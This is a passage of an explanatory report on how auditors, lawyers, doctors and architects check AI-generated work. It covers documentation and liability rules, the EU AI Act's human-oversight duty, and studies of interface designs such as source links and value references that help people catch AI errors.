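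Auditing has the most demanding rule about records. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees audits of US-listed companies. Under its standard AS 1215, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement must be able to understand from the file what procedures the auditors performed, when and how extensively they performed them, what evidence they obtained, and what they concluded. The file must also show who did the work and who reviewed it, with dates. International standards contain a similar test, and the United Kingdom follows its own version of them.

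Under the US auditing standard, a spoken explanation can clarify written evidence but can't by itself prove that auditors did work they didn't document. The three solicitors in *Cork v Smith* had no comparable obligation to document their work.

Suppose an auditor uses a language model to read 500 leases and list those that a tenant can end early. A useful file would identify the 500 documents, keep the tool's list, and record which leases a person read in full and what that person found. A note that "AI reviewed the leases" would fail the test. If the auditor read 40 leases and found two that the tool had wrongly left off its list, the outsider would also need to know what the auditor did about the other 460.

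The auditor can write such a file without reproducing the model's internal calculations. Saving the reasoning trace for each lease would add hundreds of pages and might still not show why the tool missed a clause. The rule makes the auditor's work checkable, which is easier than making the model checkable. A tool that links each entry to a page of the lease would still save a lot of time.

The Financial Reporting Council, the UK audit regulator, published guidance on AI in June 2025. The guidance works through a hypothetical AI tool and explains what auditors should document, without prescribing one method. It also separates what a firm records centrally about a tool from what belongs in the file for a particular audit. Central records make sense for validation tests, since 200 audit teams don't each need to repeat the same study. But each team still has to show why the tool suited its client's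 data.

A Financial Reporting Council review found that the largest UK audit firms had processes for approving automated tools but didn't formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. A firm could therefore know that a tool had passed its initial tests without knowing whether auditors missed more or fewer errors after they started using it.

In July 2024, PCAOB staff reported what audit firms had told them about generative AI. The firms said that they used it mainly for administration and research, that their staff remained responsible for the results, and that supervisors reviewed AI-assisted work as they would any other. The PCAOB staff didn't test whether those reviews caught errors, and the report predates many current tools. The PCAOB can inspect audit files and discipline or fine a firm whose work falls short.

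### How the professions compare

| | Law | Medicine (US) | Engineering (US) | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is answerable? | The lawyer who uses the work, and supervisors | The clinician; the maker answers for the software | The engineer in responsible charge | The engagement partner and the firm |
| What must they check? | That authorities exist and support the argument | That the recommendation suits the patient | The calculations, dimensions and safety features | That the evidence supports the conclusion |
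| Against what? | Official or reputable legal databases | The patient, test results and guidelines | Regulations, site data and calculations | Company records and outside evidence |
| What record must they keep? | Usually no log of checks | The patient's notes | Sealed documents; AI records in some states | A file that an experienced outsider can follow |
| What can follow a failure? | Costs, a fine, referral to a regulator | A malpractice claim or action on a licence | A negligence claim or action on a licence | A failed inspection, a fine or discipline |
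| Must the tool be checkable? | No | Only to qualify for the exemption from device regulation | No | No, but the auditor's work must be |

Most of these rules require little of the tool, as the last row shows. Even the US medical exemption doesn't require all medical AI to be checkable, because a company can choose to have its software regulated as a device instead.

### The European duty of human oversight

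Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to a general requirement. Companies that develop high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output when necessary.

The article also names automation bias and requires the system to enable users to stay aware that they may rely too much on its output. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A checker who isn't allowed to overrule the system would not meet this requirement. Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

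An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027.

Much professional software will fall outside the duty even then. The list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judges research and interpret the law, but not lawyers' research tools. Ordinary audit software isn't on the list either. AI that controls the safety of a power supply may be covered, but a program that drafts an engineer's drawings often won't be.

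Awareness of automation bias may also achieve less than Article 14's wording suggests. In the Pakistan trial, deliberate errors still misled the physicians after their AI course. The law would do more good if regulators asked developers to show that typical users can catch the system's errors, but the article doesn't set a minimum detection rate.

### Does making professionals liable help them check?

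The EU duty and the US independent-review condition affect how companies design their tools. *Ayinde*, Opinion 512 and responsible charge place the duty on the professional, whatever tool they use. The objection to placing it on the professional is that this can assign blame without making checking possible. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, called people in this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In her account, the nearest human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over the technology.

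The advertising designers described earlier had to use a score they couldn't test. Making them personally liable for every failed advertisement would have made them more anxious but no better able to detect a wrong score. A doctor with an unexplained risk score is in a similar position if nothing in the patient's record confirms or contradicts it.

Staff may also lack the time to check. When a company doubles its output but not its reviewers, making the person who signs liable doesn't reduce the workload. Unlike rules that refer only to the individual who signs, *Ayinde* partly deals with this by requiring those who run law firms and chambers to take measures of their own.

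Defenders of liability can reply that it gives professionals a strong reason to demand better tools. A lawyer who may have to pay for a false citation will prefer a product that links to the official text, and software companies will compete to sell one. Insurers can strengthen that reason by charging more to firms with poor checks. The professions also learn from failures. Pinsent Masons told the court that it was adding safeguards, and other firms have presumably read the judgment.

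Liability could eventually also push professionals to use AI for checking, according to the commentary in Mondaq. As AI gets better at finding inconsistencies, clients and insurers may expect them to use it. An adviser might then be negligent for missing an error that a readily available tool would have caught.

Recorded hallucination cases have fallen, and Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better technology. This is consistent with the defenders' reply, but it doesn't show that liability caused the improvement. AI companies had plenty of reason to reduce invented facts anyway, because students and programmers dislike them too.

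The reply also assumes that buyers can recognise and choose tools whose output is easier to check. A junior solicitor uses whatever the firm has bought, and a sole practitioner has little influence over a large software company. Even the largest UK audit firms weren't formally monitoring how their tools affected quality, so they would have struggled to know what to demand.

Liability therefore seems adequate where independent evidence exists and a professional can consult it without unreasonable time or expense. Legal citations are the clearest example. Where only the tool's maker has the necessary information, such as how well a risk score performed on similar patients, someone has to make the company disclose it. A large hospital could require disclosure by contract, but a small clinic would probably need a regulator to require it.

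In *Cork v Smith*, the official text of the rule was free online, but none of the three solicitors looked at it before the first letter went out. That makes it hard to blame the AI program alone, although it couldn't retrieve the text and a better program might have displayed it beside the invented version.

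## Which interface designs make AI output easier to verify?

Several tools now put evidence next to AI output, and a few researchers have measured whether this helps people catch more errors. Links to sources helped lay readers reject some wrong answers. Linking each number to the data it came from made checking faster but no more accurate. The studies with professionals are small and mostly record how people used a tool and whether they liked it.

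### Links from claims to sources

To link a claim to its source, a tool must store the document, its edition and preferably the exact passage. The user can then open the link and judge whether the passage supports the claim. An architect can do this faster if the link opens the right clause of a building code instead of the whole code, which they would have to search.

In *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight academics about using language models for literature reviews. One valued NotebookLM, a tool that answers questions about a set of documents, because it links "to the place in the paper". Another pasted titles from ChatGPT into Google Scholar to see whether the papers existed.

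The best measurement of the effect of links comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults, recruited online, eight two-choice factual questions. An AI system called Theta, invented for the study, answered half of them wrongly. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to web pages, both, or neither. In the table, people "accepted" an answer if they submitted the same answer as Theta.

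| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time spent when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 63 seconds |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 83 seconds |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 86 seconds |

Without help, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so Theta's wrong answers probably sounded more plausible than its right ones.

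Links made people accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones, whereas explanations made them accept more of both. When people saw both together, as they do in many products, they accepted nearly as many wrong answers as when they saw neither. The explanation seems to have removed most of the links' benefit.

When a wrong answer came with links alone, only 27.9% of people opened one. If the links made no difference to everyone else, the people who opened one accepted only about 42% of the wrong answers. This estimate is rough because people who click may be more careful anyway, but it suggests that the links worked fairly well for those who used them and that the bigger problem was getting people to use them.

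The sources in this experiment were also unusually helpful. They were real, relevant and mostly accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a reader who opened one had a good chance of finding the contradiction. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of AI search engines that found frequent inaccurate citations and unsupported statements. A source that exists but doesn't support the claim is harder to spot than a missing one, because the link works and the page is about the right subject. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did badly when a source appeared to back a wrong answer.

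Editing can also break a correct link between a claim and its source. Some of Nogueira and colleagues' interviewees found that when a language model rewrote their text, it moved citations to unrelated passages. Anyone who checked only that the cited paper existed would miss this error. A tool could store the wording of each claim with its link and prompt the user to check the source again whenever the wording changes.

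### Values copied from the data

Some errors are preventable because the model doesn't need to write the values itself. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a method for generating text from structured data, such as a table. Wherever a value belongs, the model writes a placeholder that names a field in the data, and an ordinary program fills in the value. In a door schedule, for instance, the model would name the fire-rating field for door 12, and the program would insert "90 minutes".

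In one design, the model inserts a reference to a data field instead of writing the number itself, and the user can point at the displayed number to see which field it came from. This prevents the model from miscopying a value, so the user mainly has to check whether it chose the right field. Three of the study's researchers judged that more than 99% of the references in 20 basketball summaries were correct. Searching the data afterwards for a matching number found the right field less than half the time, because a table of basketball statistics contains the same small numbers many times.

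The researchers then tested whether the references helped people. They asked 60 online workers to judge whether summaries of basketball games matched the official statistics. Each person checked two summaries with references and two without. The researchers had put an error in some of the summaries by replacing a value with a similar one from a different field.

People were equally likely to find the errors with or without references. With references, they decided about 20% faster and felt about 5% more confident, and 83% agreed that the references made checking easier. The added confidence is slightly worrying because they were no more accurate, although a test of this size could have missed a small difference in accuracy.

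SymGen also doesn't help people check the words around a value. A model could copy two fire ratings correctly but describe the lower one as safer. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call such text "verifiable but incorrect". They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may choose fields and words better. The result for the human checkers probably depends less on the model, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

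### A different check for each kind of claim

Most professional documents contain more than values from a table. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) built a system for reports on damaged medical devices, which an expert in Germany writes for insurers, courts and public authorities. Unlike SymGen, the system lets the model write the values and then compares them with the expert's notes.

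Before the model drafts a section, fixed rules check that the expert has supplied enough information. For an account of the damage, the rules might require either the device's type, serial number and category, or its category, a description of the damage and the party involved. If the expert's notes contain neither set, the system doesn't draft the section.

The software extracts the dates, numbers and identifiers from the draft and looks for each in the notes. It accepts a date written in another format but flags a changed serial number. Whole sentences rarely match word for word, so the software scores how close they are in meaning. It then shows the expert a list of any content in the draft that the notes don't support and any content in the notes that the draft left out.

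The researchers planted errors and ran each part of the system 100 times.

| What the software checked | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Required information, before drafting | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

The perfect score was possible because someone had listed the required information beforehand. Even for dates and numbers, the software missed about one invented value in six because it could compare only text that matched its patterns. Missing statements were the hardest to detect because the draft contained no text to compare. These figures don't measure how often the software flagged correct content, and an expert who gets too many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

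Only one expert tried the system under timed conditions, writing three reports with it and three without. Overall, he took 30% less time with it. Writing took half as long and searching documents took a third less time, but the final review took twice as long.

The longer review could mean that the expert was working through useful warnings, or just that it takes longer to check text somebody else wrote. Three reports each way are too few to tell. He had also helped develop the system, so he knew it better than most users would. Sigloch and Benzmüller didn't measure how many errors he caught, and they say they did not assess automation bias.

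### Marks for uncertainty and contradictions

A tool can also mark the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong. It might store a confidence score for each part, then highlight the low-scoring parts or word them more tentatively. The mark shows the user where to look but provides no evidence, so the user still needs a source or a calculation to check that part. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues report that in earlier studies, only some kinds of uncertainty marking helped people rely on AI appropriately.

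Users can find it hard to tell what a confidence score measures. Suppose a tool searches a product database for "Model 40 door" and finds an entry called "Model 40 door frame". The match gets a high score because the names are similar, but it is the wrong product. A user who saw "92% confident" beside the answer would reasonably assume that the figure described the answer rather than the similarity of the names.

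Contradictions are more promising because a reader can confirm them. In a study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations generated for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent.

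The experiment doesn't test highlighting directly, because nobody had highlighted these contradictions. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers suggest highlighting as a promising next step, and it might help most in long documents, where two conflicting figures could be ten pages apart. But highlighting contradictions would miss wrong answers that are consistent, and users may take an unmarked page as a sign that somebody has checked it.

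### Inspection in stages

An interface that shows what the tool searched for can help users catch mistakes that the answer doesn't reveal. For example, an architect might ask about student housing, and the tool might search for the rules on hotels. The clauses it cites would be real, and its answer would follow from them, so the architect would spot the problem much sooner by seeing the search.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows food scientists the intermediate steps behind its answers. The tool answers questions using FoodAtlas, a database of facts that software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. For many facts, the database also stores the source sentence. The tool splits the user's question into smaller ones and stores them, along with the database entry it matched to each food, chemical or disease.

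The user first sees a short summary of the evidence and a diagram linking foods, chemicals and diseases. The answer appears only after the user ticks a box confirming that they have reviewed both. They can then open a link in the diagram to read the original sentence, correct a bad match and run the question again.

The researchers put the evidence first because of an earlier trial, in which five graduate students used an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence beside it. Some of the answers contained planted errors. Several students read the answer first and then searched the tables for something that agreed with it. One accepted answers that "looked generic enough".

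Six people with food-science training then tried VArify. One doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric. The source sentence described an experiment in which researchers injected curcumin into blueberries. The same person wondered why a question about heart disease had returned so little, and found that the tool had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition.

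An ordinary citation might have exposed the blueberry error, but probably not the bad search. In both cases, the user needed enough background knowledge to be suspicious. The trial didn't count how many errors people found or missed, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that the tool improves verification.

The evidence summary is also AI-generated, so it can omit something important and lead the user to inspect the wrong things. More generally, if the tool doesn't retrieve a fact the user doesn't know, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

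### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is an interface feature that interrupts people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. It might require users to tick a box before seeing the answer, make them wait, or ask for their own judgement before showing the AI's. These features store little more than the user's first answer. They supply no new evidence, so they help only if the user can work something out unaided or has something to consult.

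*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, is the best-known test of designs that push users to think about AI output. In an experiment with 199 participants, three such designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations alone. Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, though they may need these designs least.

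Later experiments suggest that answering before seeing the AI's output only partly protects people from its influence. The dermatology physicians and the participants in the hiring experiment all answered first, but the AI still swayed some of them.

One of the six VArify users found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box that revealed the answer. Ticking such a box several times a day could also become a habit, like the approvals that software architects compared to cookie banners.

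Asking professionals for their own judgement before showing them the AI's can also take a lot of time. A radiologist may need only a minute to look at a scan first, but an architect who had to write a full code study first would save no time by using AI. It would be faster to ask the architect only for the most important result, such as the number of exits they expect. A large difference from the AI's number would be a reason to look closer, but the comparison would not reveal an error that both had made.

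### What architects asked to see

In her master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Computational aids for architects for early design phases*, Bielski (2021) explored what architects would want to know about an AI-generated floor plan. She describes an imaginary assistant called WHITE BRIDGE, which would complete an architect's sketch using layouts from existing buildings. The architect would see the suggested layout over the sketch, next to details of the source building (such as its type, location and year of construction), a daylight simulation and a confidence percentage.

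Eleven architects with about three to five years of experience watched a video of the assistant, then answered questions. Ten wanted room areas and dimensions, which the design lacked. One suggested a digital ruler. Others asked for furniture, so they could see how people would move around, or asked for supply lines.

Most of these requests concerned the layout, not how the AI had produced it. This makes sense because an architect who knows that a bedroom is 2.1 metres wide can judge it without knowing anything about the model. Seven architects also liked the daylight simulation, and one said it could be read at a glance. More than half were irritated by information about building materials, which they don't usually choose so early.

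The confidence percentage, shown as a partly filled circle, caused the most trouble. Six architects misread it, and some thought they were supposed to reach 100%. Three still misunderstood it after rereading the description. Another architect objected that the original floor plans opened full screen and covered the sketch, so the two couldn't be compared. Evidence is much less useful when people have to remember it while looking at something else.

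*Lost in Architectural Designing* (Bielski, Langenhan and colleagues, 2022), a later paper on the same interviews, adds that five architects wanted to control which buildings the assistant learned from. The assistant was built around explanations, but one of those five would have ignored them and accepted its first suggestion because "it is an artificial intelligence, it knows what it is doing".

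Bielski and colleagues conclude that the explanations successfully addressed the biases they targeted, such as looking only for examples that support a favourite idea. The interviews can't establish that, because none of the architects used the assistant on a project and the researchers didn't compare it with a version without explanations. The study is better evidence of what architects want than of what would help them catch a bad layout.

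### Rules that run on a building model

Some of an architect's checks are the same on every project, and a program can do them. This requires a building information model, a digital model that stores a door as an object with a width, a fire rating and a room on each side, rather than as the few lines that represent it on an ordinary drawing.

For the exit study described earlier, a program could read each room's use and area from the model, look up the code's area per person and calculate the occupant load. If the load exceeded the limit for a single exit, the program would count the exits. It would list each office that failed, along with the clause, the values used and the calculation.

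Anyone who runs the same version of the rule on the same model gets the same list, because the program always follows the same steps. Language models, however, can change their answer when asked exactly the same question again, as they did in several studies that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues cite.

Repeatable results can still be wrong. If a conference room is labelled as storage, the program will undercount the people in it every time. If the programmer overlooked a local amendment, the mistake will affect every project that uses the rule. An architect who relies on the list should know which edition of the code the rule follows and check the room labels and areas in the model. A clean list also covers only the clauses that somebody has turned into rules.

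Building code rules about widths, areas, counts and ratings are the easiest to program. Walking distances are harder because they may depend on desks that aren't in the building model yet. Some requirements contain words such as "adequate" or "practicable", or leave the decision to the building official. A programmer could replace "adequate" with a number, but the program would then check the programmer's interpretation instead of the building code.

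A program also can't use facts that nobody has entered, such as a client's remark that more people will work in the office than the code assumes.

A language model could draft the rules from the text of the code. An expert would then check each rule once, test it on rooms with known answers, and let the ordinary program apply it. The results are easier to verify than if a language model judged every room.

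### A specification paragraph, claim by claim

Suppose a language model drafts the following paragraph for an office building. The product, the standard and all the values are invented.

> All Stair A doors on levels 1 to 4 shall be Model 40 steel doors with a 90-minute fire rating to standard FD-7 (2016), and shall reduce sound by 35 decibels.

The paragraph reads well and nothing in it looks odd. A tool could split it into four claims and keep a record for each, much like the verification record for the exit study.

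| Claim | Source | Edition | Test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD-7 (2016) is the right standard | City building code | 2024 | Find which edition of FD-7 the code requires | Wrong: the code requires the 2022 edition |
| The doors have a 90-minute fire rating | Model 40 fire certificate | 2025 | Compare it with the rating that the code requires for Stair A | Confirmed, under FD-7 (2022) |
| The doors reduce sound by 35 decibels | Model 40 data sheet | 2025 | Find the figure for the version in the door schedule | Unsupported: the figure is for doors without windows, and these have windows |
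| The requirements cover all Stair A doors on levels 1 to 4 | Floor plans | Revision C | Compare the paragraph with the doors on each plan | Confirmed |

The second version makes two problems easy to see. The architect can correct the edition in a few seconds, since the certificate already refers to the right one. The sound claim takes more thought, because the architect has to choose between finding another door, removing the windows and accepting more noise.

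The sound claim also shows why the test matters as much as the source. The data sheet is real and contains the figure of 35 decibels, so software that only looked for that figure would have marked the claim as confirmed.

Neither version mentions that the doors need a device to close them. Fire doors in exit stairs normally have to close by themselves, because a door left open won't keep smoke out of the stair. The table has a row for each claim in the paragraph, so it has no row for a requirement that the model left out. Once the architect fixes the two problems, the table will show four confirmed claims and look complete.

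To find the omission, somebody has to start with what the doors need and check whether the text covers it. The office could keep a list of what a fire-door specification must include, such as frames, glazing, closers and latches, and have software check each draft against it. Sigloch and Benzmüller's software detected all the missing required information in this way. The list would help only with items that somebody had thought to include. The closers may also be in the door hardware specification, so the architect would need to look there before calling their absence a mistake.

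### How strong is the evidence for each design?

The table starts with the designs that have the best evidence of helping people catch more errors. User opinion has its own column because it often doesn't match that evidence.

| Design | Who took part | Errors that people caught | Time | What users thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | 308 lay adults | Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 78.2% to 68.2%; with an explanation, from 82.8% to 76.9% | 30 seconds longer on wrong answers without an explanation | Felt more confident and rated answers more highly |
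| Prompts to think first | 199 participants in the 2021 experiment | Less over-reliance than with explanations alone | Depends on the task | Gave the most effective designs the worst ratings |
| Values copied from data | 60 online workers | No difference | About 20% faster | 83% found checking easier |
| A different check for each kind of claim | One expert | Not measured; the software found 72% to 83% of invented content | 30% less overall, but the final review took twice as long | 62.5 out of 100 for usability |
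| Inspection in stages | Six food scientists | Not measured | Not measured | Mixed |
| Explained layouts | 11 architects | Not measured | Not measured | Mostly positive, but six misread the confidence score |

The table leaves out rules that run on a building model because their repeatability comes from how they work. These rules may not help architects catch more errors overall, since a check that finds no problems could make them less careful about everything the rules don't cover.

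The first two designs have the best evidence, but it comes from people who weren't checking their own professional work. An engineer might open more links than an online worker answering trivia, because a mistake could have far worse consequences. But an engineer with many links to check and little time might open fewer.

The designs would probably work better together. Copied values prevent one kind of error, a link lets the user check the meaning, and a list of required items can reveal some omissions. But no study in the table tested such a combination, and the experiment with links and explanations suggests that one feature can undo the benefit of another.

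User ratings are a poor substitute for measuring errors. When Theta's answer was wrong, people rated its justification 5.51 out of 7 if it came with only an explanation and 3.90 if it came with only links. They also accepted more of the wrong answers that came with explanations. A firm that chose between tools with these two designs by asking staff which answers seemed better justified would have picked the one that misled them more often. It would learn more by planting the same errors in drafts from both tools and counting how many its staff catch.
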